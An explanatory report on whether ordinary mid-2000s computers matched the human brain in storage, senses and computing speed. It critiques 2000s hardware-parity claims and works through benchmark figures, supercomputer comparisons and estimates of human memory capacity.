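# Did mid-2000s computer hardware match the human brain in memory, senses and computation?

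## The claim and how it is argued

In the 2000s several writers on artificial intelligence held that the necessary hardware already existed and only the software was missing. They claimed that ordinary disks, cameras, microphones and processors equalled or exceeded the human brain and its senses, or were at least good enough for an artificial mind. A forecaster could estimate the date of human-level AI by extending the curve of computer speed only if the obstacle was slow hardware rather than software.

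The core of the claim is hardware parity: a machine equals or exceeds the human brain on a stated physical measure, such as bits stored or operations per second. Writers rarely set out the whole argument, but it comes to this:

1. The human brain has capacity X on some physical measure.
2. A cheap machine has a capacity of at least X on the same measure.
3. Capacity on such measures is all that intelligence needs from hardware.
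4. Therefore only the software is missing.

Storage, sight, hearing and computation each have their own measure. A PC can exceed the brain on one and fall far short on another, so anyone claiming that hardware matched the brain has to show it for each measure.

The premise that only capacity matters usually gets the least attention. Jan-Willem Bats (2005), in *Singularity FAQ for Dummies*, gave the common argument for it, that people are machines of a certain speed and are intelligent, so a computer of that speed must be fast enough. Yet he also suspected that speed alone would not be enough, and that the hardware would probably have to be a three-dimensional network able to rewire itself, unlike the flat chips of the day. He then took much of this back, since an ordinary flat chip can run any neural network as an algorithm. One of his readers objected that the brain has no software, because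 its structure changes with experience. A computer can store a network's changing connections in memory as data, which weakens the objection. But the brain's changing structure does mean that the same tissue computes and remembers, which makes its "hardware" hard to measure on its own.

It is easy to read too much into the word "only" in the conclusion. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and forecaster, agreed in an exchange on the website Edge that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and Bats called the software by far the hardest part. Even a sound version of the argument would rule out hardware as an obstacle without establishing how hard the software is.

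### Units and terms

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A byte is eight bits and has 256 possible values, enough for a letter or a digit. In *Understanding Moore’s Law and the exponential growth of technology*, Richard Lawhern (2026) puts the King James Bible at about five megabytes, or five million bytes.

How many bytes something takes depends on what one counts. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Software and the Singularity*, the former Microsoft programmer Keith Curtis gives the example of a one-million-pixel photograph. The image takes three million bytes of memory, but the fact that it shows one's own house takes only some tens of bytes. Both counts are correct, and they differ by a factor of about 100,000.

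The figures for brains and computers are so large that writers give them as powers of ten. For example, 10¹¹ is 100 billion. To multiply two powers of ten, one adds the exponents. In an article for the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Beyond AI* appeared in 2007, rated everything by the exponent of its operations per second. On his scale, a person doing sums with pencil and paper rates about minus two, or one operation every hundred seconds, while the same person's brain, measured by the firing of its nerve cells, rates 16. Every electronic computer rates above minus two, but no PC of the period came near 16.

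A neuron, or nerve cell, fires by sending a brief electrical pulse towards other neurons, and it signals to them through junctions called synapses. Most writers of the period assumed that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, but they agreed less about the number of synapses. Bats assumed a thousand connections per neuron, while Hall allowed up to ten thousand.

Processor speed is commonly measured in MIPS or FLOP/s. MIPS means millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single step of a program, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching one from memory. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. The two units measure different work, but people converted freely between them. Keith Wiley (2008) did so explicitly in *How Smart Can an Apple IIe Be?*. He took a Mac with four processor cores, each running at 2.66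 billion cycles per second, and assumed one FLOP per core per cycle, which gave 10.64 billion FLOP/s. He then counted each FLOP as one instruction and rounded the result to 10,000 MIPS, or 10¹⁰ instructions per second. He added that factors of two or four did not interest him, which seems fair for comparisons with the brain, since the other uncertainties are much larger.

### Marshall Brain's comparison

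Marshall Brain (2005), in *Fun facts*, applied the method in two paragraphs. Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, had found a page of figures about the human brain and wanted to know how the eye compares with a digital camera. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has about 120 million rods, which register light without colour, and about 5 million cones, which register colour. He matched one rod with one pixel and concluded that each eye is a 120-megapixel camera. He thought the cone count was misleading, because most cones serve a small part of the view and the eye flicks about to build up a larger colour picture. That is a reasonable point about cones, but his result depends on the choice to count rods. Matching pixels with cones would have given 5 megapixels, a twenty-fourth of his figure.

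For processing, he compared neurons with transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The brain has 100 billion neurons, 250 times the number of transistors in the processors of the most powerful personal computers of August 2005, which had about 0.4 billion. He expected chips to close the gap within 15 years. That would take eight doublings, one every two years or slightly less, in line with Moore's law, the long-running tendency of transistor counts to double about every two years. He allowed that a neuron might be much more powerful than a transistor, and in that case he estimated that desktop PCs were 30 years away from matching the brain.

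The post contains no calculation for the 30 years, but one can work backwards. If 15 years bring a factor of 250, another 15 bring another 250, so he was in effect counting one neuron as about 250 transistors. Nothing in the post supports that ratio, though half of the forecast depends on it.

The first reader to comment rejected the match entirely. The reader wrote that a transistor is a poor match for a neuron and that a processor's instruction should be compared with a neuron's signal instead, citing Bats's FAQ for the reasons. Bats had argued there, a month earlier, that a firing neuron passes on about 5 bits of information, which the receiving neuron uses to compute an output. A processor likewise takes in an instruction, computes and gives an output. He said both are very basic elements of complex machines.

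He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each and 200 firings per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ signals per second for the whole brain. He then settled on 10¹⁴, two orders of magnitude lower, arguing that his inputs were deliberately high and that most people thought 10¹⁴ more accurate. By that standard, some supercomputers of 2005 already matched the brain, and a $1,000 processor would do so by 2020.

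The result depends heavily on which brain figure is compared with which PC figure. Below, the brain's figures come from Marshall Brain and Bats. The PC's transistor count, 0.4 billion, is also Marshall Brain's, but its clock speed and instruction rate are those of Wiley's desktop, a later machine, which slightly favors the PC.

| What counts as equal | Brain | PC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron and one transistor | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁸ | PC short by a factor of 250 |
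| One firing and one switching of a transistor | 2 × 10¹³ per second | at most 10¹⁸ per second | PC ahead by a factor of 50,000 |
| One firing and one instruction | 2 × 10¹³ per second | 10¹⁰ per second | PC short by a factor of 2,000 |
| One signal at a synapse and one instruction | 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | 10¹⁰ per second | PC short by a factor of 2 million |

Nobody in the exchange defended counting every time a transistor switches, and a real chip does not switch all its transistors in every cycle. But this count only adds speed to Marshall Brain's own comparison, and it turns the shortfall he found into a huge surplus. The best and worst results for the PC differ by eleven orders of magnitude, without any new fact about brains or chips.

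The reader who objected was right that counting neurons and transistors leaves out how fast each one works, although, as Bats himself pointed out, electronic hardware was already millions of times faster than a neuron. Comparing instructions with signals accounts for speed, because both can be counted per second. But the argument fails when it treats one signal as equal to one instruction. Calling both "basic elements" doesn't justify this, because a transistor is a basic element too. The comparison requires an estimate of how many instructions a program needs to reproduce what a signal does inside the receiving cell, and neither Bats nor the reader offered one.

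Bats wrote that if 10¹⁴ turned out to be the wrong order of magnitude, predictions would shift by only a few years. That is about right for an error of one order of magnitude, because a factor of ten takes a little over three doublings, or five to seven years at the usual pace of Moore's law. An error of eleven orders of magnitude would shift the predictions by more than half a century.

Further down the same page, another reader simply asserted that processors were already much faster than the human brain. Someone replied that they were much faster than a single neuron but nowhere near as fast as a whole brain.

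### Parity and sufficiency

The claim that a single PC matched the human brain was made without supporting argument, and the well-known forecasters of the time did not accept it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. According to Hall's article for the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil consistently named 2029 as the year for truly human-level machines.

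By late 2005 there was a respectable case that the largest supercomputer, though not a PC, matched the brain's computing power. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), had forecast that the best supercomputers would reach the lower end of his range for the brain between 2004 and 2008. In a postscript of October 2005, he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it. The upper end of his range was a thousand times higher, so the machine matched the brain only if the low estimate is right. Bostrom also noted that AI researchers don't necessarily get to use the world's best supercomputers and might wait up to another decade for comparable machines.

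Sufficiency is the claim that the machine is enough for human-level intelligence, even if the brain does more. Let B be the brain's capacity on some measure, M the machine's, and R the least that any human-level program would need. Parity means M ≥ B, while sufficiency means M ≥ R. Since brains produce human intelligence, R should be no larger than B if the conversion rate between brain and computer is right. Parity on a measure therefore implies sufficiency on that measure, but not the reverse. If the brain is wasteful, a PC could fall short of it by a factor of 10,000 and still have more capacity than it needs, so a synapse count could disprove parity without disproving sufficiency.

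Most of the prominent optimists were defending sufficiency, the claim that existing hardware was enough for AI. Hall reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, kept insisting that existing processing power was adequate. Minsky told Discover that with five good programmers he could probably build his thinking machine in three to five years, and he did not mention needing a faster computer. Curtis held that the benefits of smart software need not wait for further progress in Moore's law. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them", but acknowledged that some people thought much faster computers were necessary as well as new ideas.

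Peter Voss ran a company that was trying to build a general-purpose AI. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) called current hardware and software adequate for practical systems, given the right design, and reported that his prototype ran on a single conventional PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. But the prototype aimed at roughly animal-level ability, and he conceded that scaling it up to human-level storage and processing would take "very substantial resources". In a December 2005 lecture, published as Voss (2006), he said that no fundamental technology still needed inventing and that his company projected success in three to six years. That period ended in 2011 without such a system, which counts against his forecast but doesn't show whether the PC or the design was at fault.

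A test that Wiley proposed has the same ambiguity. He read published estimates for an insect or a spider as ranging from about 100 to 100,000 MIPS, so his 10,000-MIPS desktop should have been around insect level or past it. Yet it could do nothing like what an insect does, and he doubted that researchers could program a robotic housefly even if they were given one with a 2008 processor inside. He took this as evidence that AI was mainly a software problem. He may be right, but the desktop could also have fallen short because the estimates were too low. To find out which, someone would have to write the program and measure how much computing power it needs.

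The view that existing hardware is enough for human-level AI persisted after the 2000s. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 is enough for human-level AI at human speed. That PC is far faster than any machine Minsky or McCarthy had in mind, so someone can agree with this estimate without accepting the claim about 2005.

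Bostrom wrote that video cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already supply a learning machine with a steady flow of information about the world. His argument requires only that these inputs be sufficient for learning, so a camera need not equal an eye. Voss argued that even less would be enough, because deaf, blind and severely paralysed people can attain high intelligence.

### The four steps of a comparison

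Bats moved within one answer between a games console, a $1,000 processor and the supercomputers of the day, and each gives a different result. This report instead uses one reference PC, a typical desktop computer of late 2005, with the same specifications for memory, sight and computation.

The next step is to choose the human quantity and justify it. For sight, it could be the number of rods or cones, or the finest detail a person can make out. For memory, there are at least two options. Functional capacity is how much information people retain, as measured from their behaviour. Structural capacity is how much the brain's parts could hold, estimated by counting synapses and the states each can take.

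The next step is to convert both sides to one unit and state the conversion rate. Some conversions are just arithmetic, such as bits into bytes. Others, such as signals into instructions, depend on a theory of how the brain works, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

The ratio of a PC's capacity to the brain's measures parity in that capacity alone. A PC that stores more than a person remembers has parity in storage, whatever its processor can do. If it computes ten thousand times less than the brain, it lacks parity in computation but may still be sufficient. Settling whether it is requires either a program that runs on it or a good reason to think that no such program can exist.

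## What a mid-2000s computer could store and compute

In the autumn of 2005 a new desktop computer cost anything from $249 to well over $1,500. The reference PC comes from the middle of that range:

- a Pentium 4 processor with one core, running at 3 GHz, or 3 billion cycles per second
- 1 GB of working memory, which holds whatever the processor is using at the moment
- a memory bandwidth of about 6 GB/s, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor
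- a 250 GB hard disk that reads about 60 MB/s and needs about 10 milliseconds to reach data stored elsewhere on it
- a price of about $800, including a screen

### Checking the figures

*Mid-Range Buyer's Guide, September 2005* (Walton, 2005) listed a 3 GHz Pentium 4 at $175 to $180, 1 GB of memory at $83 to $89 and a 250 GB disk at $120. Walton considered 1 GB the minimum for a good mid-range machine. *HP Hopes to Gain Ground With Cheap PCs* (Spooner, 2005) described a $599 Hewlett-Packard desktop with a 2.93 GHz Pentium 4 and a flat screen. It had less memory and a smaller disk, and adding the memory and disk Walton listed would bring the price to about $800.

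A buyer could get two cores for slightly more money. Spooner reported a Hewlett-Packard machine with two 2 GHz cores, 1 GB of memory and a 250 GB disk for $849, and a similar Gateway machine for $899. A second core doubles the theoretical speed, but that matters little when the gaps in question are factors of thousands.

One of Walton's memory choices was PC-3200, named for its bandwidth of 3,200 megabytes per second per module. Two modules working in parallel can deliver 6.4 GB/s, which is also the limit of the processor's connection to memory. Real programs get less.

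The two disk speeds are round working figures for a disk that spins 7,200 times a minute. The 10 milliseconds is a little generous, since the disk needs 4 milliseconds on average to rotate to the right spot, which leaves only 6 for moving the arm. Much higher reading speeds are easy to find in advertisements of the time, but these are limits on the disk's connection, and the spinning disk could not supply data that fast. Guru3D's *PC Buyer's Guide Christmas 2005* (2005) gives limits of 300 MB/s for the newer type of connection and 150 MB/s for the older one.

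Reading all 1 GB of working memory at 6 GB/s takes about a sixth of a second. Reading the whole 250 GB disk takes about 70 minutes at the disk's own speed of 60 MB/s, which is slower than the connection's 300 MB/s. So a program that has to read all of memory for each answer can give at most six answers a second, and one that has to read the whole disk can give about twenty a day.

Reading the whole disk takes 70 minutes only if the program reads it from end to end. If the program reads 4,000 bytes at a time from scattered locations, the 10-millisecond delays limit it to about 100 reads a second, or 0.4 MB/s. At that rate, reading the whole disk takes about a week.

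### Peak and sustained speed

A processor's peak speed is its clock speed multiplied by the number of operations it can complete in each cycle. A contributor to the Beowulf mailing list, a forum for people who built clusters of PCs, explained that for machines with several cores, this is also multiplied by the number of cores. The number of operations per cycle depends on how precise the numbers are. According to FFTW's *Pentium4 3.06GHz*, a benchmark page for a mathematical software library, the Pentium 4 could handle two 8-byte double-precision numbers or four 4-byte single-precision numbers at once. The reference PC therefore has a peak of 3 × 2 = 6 billion FLOP/s in double precision and 12 billion in single precision. Wiley's assumption of one operation per cycle would have given it 3 billion.

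Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002), in *The LINPACK Benchmark*, describe a computer's peak speed as a limit that the manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed. Their benchmark, LINPACK, times a computer as it solves a large set of simultaneous equations. On a small version with 100 equations, a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 reached 1.19 billion FLOP/s, or 23.5% of its 5.06 billion peak. The eight processors they listed ranged from 11% to 46% of peak.

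The shortfall arises mainly because the processor does arithmetic faster than it can move numbers to and from memory. Suppose a program goes through two long lists, multiplies each number in the first by a constant, adds the matching number from the second and stores the result. Each step takes two operations but moves three numbers, or 24 bytes in double precision. At 6 GB/s, the reference PC can do 250 million steps a second, or 500 million FLOP/s. That is a twelfth of its peak, and a faster processor would not make the program run any faster.

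The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory ran this calculation for *Comparison of Pentium4 and AMD 1900+ performance*. A 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 reached 1,523 million FLOP/s when the lists were short enough to fit in the cache, a small and very fast memory on the chip. With long lists, its speed fell to 176 million FLOP/s. The laboratory considered the lower figure more typical of simulations of three-dimensional physical systems.

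Other calculations reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about 2 billion operations but involves only 3 million numbers, so a well-written program can keep the processor busy. Nawrocki, a user of Intel's online forum, reported that two software libraries for this task reached about 85% of peak speed and a third reached 93%. At those rates, the reference PC would run at 5.1 to 5.6 billion FLOP/s.

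A sustained speed of 5 billion FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable estimate for the reference PC, assuming good software and a suitable task. The speed could be ten times lower for a program that keeps fetching new data, or twice as high for one that needs only single precision. The error in this estimate is mostly in the PC's favour, so a shortfall calculated from it is more likely to be too small than too large.

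Some estimates for the brain are in MIPS. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, converted between the units with a rule that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to real computers: millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. By that rule, a PC that performs 5 billion FLOP/s runs at about 5,600 MIPS, so its speed in MIPS is nearly the same number as its speed in millions of FLOP/s.

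### BlueGene/L

The fastest computer in the world in November 2005 was IBM's BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. TOP500's supercomputer ranking, *November 2005*, gives it 280.6 trillion FLOP/s on the LINPACK benchmark and a peak of 367 trillion. It drew 1,433 kilowatts. The laboratory put the cost at under $100 million in *Lab's new BlueGene/L re-establishes U.S. dominance in supercomputers*, and Tech Monitor reported a price of around $100 million.

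| | Reference PC | BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 1 at 3 GHz | 131,072 at 0.7 GHz |
| Peak speed, double precision | 6 billion FLOP/s | 367 trillion FLOP/s |
| Sustained speed | 5 billion FLOP/s | 281 trillion FLOP/s |
| Working memory | 1 GB | 32 TB (32,000 GB) |
| Price | about $800 | about $100 million |

Each of BlueGene/L's cores ran LINPACK at about 2 billion FLOP/s, slower than the reference PC. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) explains that IBM chose slow processors because they used little space and power, so two fitted on one chip and 64 racks could hold them all. The whole machine was as fast on LINPACK as about 56,000 reference PCs. That many PCs would have cost about $45 million, less than half the supercomputer's price, but they would have lacked the fast network that let its processors work together on one problem.

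How much that network helps depends on the problem. Moreira and Salapura report over 200 trillion FLOP/s, more than half of peak, on Qbox, a real scientific program. But in its results on the HPC Challenge benchmarks, the machine reached only 2.2 trillion on a very large Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies and requires the processors to exchange data constantly. It ran LINPACK there over 100 times faster, at 259 trillion. The run's settings favoured LINPACK, so other settings might have improved the Fourier result, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

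HPC Challenge also measured how quickly the processors could read their own memory. Together they could read about 160 TB/s, enough to go through all 32 TB in just over a fifth of a second. The reference PC needs about as long to read its single gigabyte.

### Graphics processors

PCs of the period could also contain a graphics processor, which was faster than the main processor. It calculates the colours of many image points at the same time, so its designers fill the chip with simple arithmetic units. Walton recommended a $379 graphics card, the GeForce 7800 GT, for people who played games. In single precision, a card of that class had a peak of very roughly 100 billion FLOP/s, about eight times that of the reference PC without the card.

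The reference PC doesn't include a graphics card, because most desktops didn't have one. Walton thought the basic graphics built into a PC were perfectly adequate for business use, and the card would have raised the price by almost half.

It was also hard to use such a card for anything but pictures. In 2005 a programmer generally had to express the calculation as drawing. This meant storing the numbers as the colours of an image, writing the formula as a rule for colouring each point, letting the card draw the result and then reading the colours back as numbers. The work also had to split into thousands of similar, independent pieces. In 2007 the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write calculations for its chips directly in a version of the programming language C, though the work still had to be split in this way.

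Speeds rose quickly. While BlueGene/L still led the ranking at 280 trillion FLOP/s, TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title* put a desktop with two high-end graphics chips and a four-core processor at just over one trillion. (The article also explains 280 trillion as "280 million" operations per second, which is a million times too low.) Hall reported in his article for the Foresight Institute that by 2009 about $500 bought a couple of trillion FLOP/s.

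Hall predicted in 2007 that a $1,000 machine would reach his estimate of what AI needed, about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, around 2020. Two years later he wrote that graphics processors had put a machine that fast within a hobbyist's reach. By his figures, though, it would have taken about 16 graphics cards, which would have cost $8,000 without the computers to hold them. His date moved eleven years earlier partly because chips got faster and partly because he allowed a higher price.

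### How the choice of machine changes the result

The table compares these machines with 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure Bats adopts for the brain. This figure is only a fixed reference point here, and the table counts one operation as one FLOP.

| Machine and way of counting | FLOP/s | Compared with 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference PC, fetching new data constantly | 5 × 10⁸ | short by a factor of 200,000 |
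| Reference PC, sustained | 5 × 10⁹ | short by a factor of 20,000 |
| Reference PC, single-precision peak | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | short by a factor of 8,000 |
| $500 of graphics processors in 2009, peak | 2 × 10¹² | short by a factor of 50 |
| BlueGene/L, Fourier transform | 2.2 × 10¹² | short by a factor of 45 |
| $1 million of reference PCs, sustained | 6 × 10¹² | short by a factor of 16 |
| BlueGene/L, LINPACK | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | ahead by a factor of 3 |

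The result changes by nearly six orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom, although the figure for the brain stays fixed. A claim that "computers" of the 2000s matched the brain could refer to any of these rows. eWEEK's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported in November 2005 that BlueGene/L ran nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. This matches the bottom row, so the report apparently used 10¹⁴ for the brain and the LINPACK speed for the machine. It also described the machine as roughly the size of a big-screen television, but BlueGene/L filled 64 racks.

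How much a computer could store and compute depended nearly as much on its year as on its type. In a talk in October 2000, published as *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* (2001), the computer scientist Raj Reddy said that a new PC that year could perform a billion operations per second and had a billion bits (125 MB) of memory, for under $2,000. A 30 GB disk cost about $100. Five years later, the reference PC had eight times the memory and eight times the disk space for less than half the price. The graphics processors of 2009 were 2,000 times as fast as Reddy's PC.

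The graphics processors of 2009 were 400 times faster than the reference PC, and ordinary progress explains only part of that gap. Hall estimated that computers gained two and a half orders of magnitude per decade at a given price, which would make them about ten times faster in the four years after 2005. Much of the remaining difference comes from the switch to a more specialised chip, and some comes from comparing a peak speed with a sustained one.

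Moravec expected machines with human-like performance to make economic sense only when they cost less than a person, at about $1,000 for the "brain". Grace put the threshold at about $1 million, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces someone who earns $50 an hour would be worth roughly that much. She estimated that computing became ten times cheaper about every four years, so a budget 1,000 times larger brings forward the date when such machines make economic sense by about twelve years. Her threshold seems better for predicting when a company would first build one. But it doesn't support the claim that an ordinary PC of 2005 matched the brain, because that claim is about a computer at an ordinary PC's price.

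## Comparing a hard disk with human memory

The reference PC's 250 GB disk holds two trillion bits, about 2,000 times as much as a person remembers, by one well-known estimate. Another estimate is that the brain's memory is as large as 40 to 400 such disks. Both could be right, because the first is an estimate of functional capacity and the second of structural capacity.

### Landauer's billion bits

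Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, published the best-known estimate of functional capacity in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), the computer scientist Merkle likened Landauer's method to testing a telephone line from the past to the future by measuring the information that goes in and comes out.

Landauer first estimated how fast people take in information. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory could raise the score. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material, which showed how many answers people could get right by clever guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the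 groups' scores into bits and divided by the time spent learning. According to Merkle, the rate was very nearly two bits per second for every kind of material.

At two bits per second, a person who is awake for 16 hours takes in about 115,000 bits a day, or 42 million a year. Over 70 years that is 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 MB, which fits Merkle's "few hundred megabytes".

People also forget, so Landauer estimated the rate of loss. His various estimates of how much people retain were about a billion bits, or 125 MB. At two bits per second, a person takes in a billion bits in 24 years, so on these round figures a 70-year-old would still have about a third of what they had learned.

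He also asked how much information people must have in memory to do what they do. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that he used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each. For a vocabulary of 40,000 words, that makes at most two million bits. This is a tiny part of a billion bits, so nearly all of the billion would have to be other knowledge, such as meanings, faces, places and events.

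Merkle thought Landauer's total was probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Even if it were ten times too low, the disk would still be 200 times larger.

### Tests with thousands of pictures

The bits in a remembered picture are harder to count. Landauer imagined that memory gives each picture a random code and keeps only the code. In the test, a person sees an old picture beside a new one and has to pick the old one. If the new picture's code happens to match a code already in memory, both pictures seem familiar and the person has to guess. Shorter codes match by chance more often, so one can estimate the length of the code from the number of mistakes.

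In the largest of the classic experiments, Standing (1973, *Learning 10,000 Pictures*) showed five students 2,000 slides a day for five days, each for 5 seconds with a gap of 0.6 seconds. He then tested them on 160 pairs, and they made 27 mistakes on average, or 83% correct. Someone who guesses is right half the time, so 27 mistakes imply about 54 guesses. The students therefore recognised about 106 of the 160 pictures, which corresponds to about 6,600 of the 10,000.

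In Landauer's model, an error rate of 17% means about 34% of the new pictures matched a stored code. With 10,000 codes in use, this implies about 24,000 possible codes, so each picture's code takes between 14 and 15 bits. The whole set comes to about 145,000 bits, or 18 KB. The slides ran for 56,000 seconds, so the students took in about 2.6 bits per second, close to the rate Merkle reports.

Standing found no sign of memory filling up. When he showed people ten times as many ordinary pictures, they retained about eight and a half times as many. This supports Landauer's assumption that people can keep learning at a fairly steady rate. But his lifetime figure of a billion bits is about 7,000 times the 145,000 bits from the largest experiment, so it is a long extrapolation.

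It also extrapolates from days to decades. Standing tested one group immediately after they saw 1,000 especially striking pictures, and they retained about 992. Another group took the test two days later and retained about 880. If people kept losing 11% every two days, they would have almost nothing left after a few months. Forgetting must therefore slow down, and the lifetime total depends on how much it slows. People also vary in how much they retain. One of Standing's students retained only 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures, while the average was 770.

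Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, pointed out that in older experiments the new picture in each pair was usually very different from the old one, so people only had to remember that they had seen a wedding and not a beach. The researchers showed people 2,500 objects for 3 seconds each over five and a half hours, then tested them with pairs of pictures, some more alike than others. People were right 92% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

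By Landauer's method, the easiest of these tests requires 13.8 bits per picture. Brady and colleagues added two bits for telling similar objects apart and two for the object's state, for a total of 17.8. They described this as an increase of an order of magnitude because the number of possible codes rises from about 14,000 to 228,000. But the storage a memory needs depends on the number of bits, which rises by only 29%. If Landauer's whole estimate grew by 29%, it would reach about 160 MB, and the disk would still be about 1,500 times larger.

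A bigger problem is that these codes don't reflect what is in the pictures. Brady and colleagues note that the model's code length is the same for someone who remembers 80 of 100 landscapes as for someone who remembers 80 of 100 coloured letters. They write that measuring the true visual capacity would require knowing how the brain encodes visual information.

A computer could beat Standing's students by calculating a 15-bit checksum from each picture file, storing the 10,000 checksums in 19 KB, and picking whichever picture had a checksum on the list. It would score about 87%, but it could not describe any of the pictures. If someone slightly brightened an old photograph, its checksum would change and the computer would no longer recognise it. Landauer's figure is therefore best read as the least information that could produce people's scores, assuming an ideal code. People may actually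 store much more.

Other research suggests the estimate may be too high or too low. *Keeping it real*, a review of research on visual memory, reports that different kinds of memory test indicated a more modest capacity, though with no significant loss of detail in what people did remember. *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz, 2017) found that people also store some things they are not trying to learn. Volunteers watched for repeated words printed over pictures that changed every 0.7 seconds. In a surprise test afterwards, they recognised the pictures well above chance. A rate based on deliberate learning would leave out such memories.

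Human memory can also be compared with the disk by estimating how much information comes in. Trevelyan (2026), in *life at 10 bits per second*, describes a controversial paper in which Zheng Jieyu and Markus Meister argue that conscious thought runs at only about 10 bits per second. Storing all of those bits for 70 years would take 1.8 GB, and the disk could hold more than 130 times that much. But Trevelyan also notes that the senses send the brain gigabits every second. At one gigabit per second, the disk would be full in 33 minutes, so it has the advantage only if the brain discards nearly everything that comes in.

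### How many bytes a language takes

Mollica and Piantadosi studied one part of human knowledge, language, in more detail. They asked how uncertain someone is about a language before and after learning it, and how many bits it takes to get from one state to the other.

| What an English speaker has learned | Best guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| The sounds of the language | 750 |
| The sound sequence of each word | 400,000 |
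| The meanings of words | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |

The total for language is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.6 MB, and the disk could hold 160,000 copies of it. Over 18 years, that is about 1,900 bits a day, under 2% of the 115,000 bits a day that Landauer's rate allows. This is consistent with an estimate of a billion bits for all of memory, but doesn't confirm it, because the total covers only language.

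Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi treated a word's meaning as a position in a space of 300 dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together, and counted one bit per dimension for each of 40,000 words. With 500 dimensions and two bits for each, meanings would take 40 million bits. If a child were instead born with all 40,000 concepts and only had to learn which word goes with each concept, they would take about 554,000 bits. The estimate leaves out some of what speakers know, including how to use language in a conversation and which words are likely to follow one another.

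Their figure for the sound of a word is 10 bits, well below Landauer's 30 to 50, because English words follow patterns. An average word takes 43 bits if a learner knows only how common each sound is, but 16 if they also know which sounds tend to follow the previous three. The same word needs less space in a memory that already contains the patterns, so the number of bytes depends on what else is stored and how well it is organised.

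### Counting synapses

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later a neuroscience institute, estimated the brain's structural capacity in 2004. He assumed 32 trillion synapses in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and two bits per synapse. That gives 8 TB, enough to fill about eighty of the 100 GB hard drives then common in PCs, or 32 of the reference PC's larger disks.

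AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* estimates that the brain holds 10 to 100 TB, but gives no derivation. Storing 0.8 to 8 bits in each of 100 trillion synapses would produce the same range. That estimate is 40 to 400 times the capacity of the reference disk. At the $120 that Walton listed for such a disk, buying enough disks to make up the difference would have cost roughly $5,000 to $48,000, which a well-funded laboratory could have afforded.

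For a long time, the number of bits per synapse was mostly a guess. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to estimate it from synapse size, since larger synapses are generally stronger. They used electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, and looked for places where one neuron made two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses in each pair had received the same signals, so experience should have made them the same size. Any difference between them reflects how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's size.

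In 17 pairs from three rats, the two synapses were nearly identical, with a typical variation of about 8%. Across all the synapses in the sample, the largest was about 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then asked how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range. With a variation of 8.3% and their chosen standard for telling two sizes apart, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before:

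number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

Choosing one of 26 equally likely sizes takes log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. A stricter standard gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of standard has little effect on the result. Both figures depend on a small number of synapse pairs from one region of the rat brain. In that sample, some sizes were much more common than others, which would reduce the average information per synapse.

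If 100 trillion human synapses each held 4.7 bits, the total would be 59 TB, or 235 disks. Merkle quotes estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which give totals from 6 to 590 TB. The number of synapses therefore adds more uncertainty than the measurement of their sizes. Even with the lowest count and only one bit per synapse, the total is 1.25 TB, five times what the disk holds.

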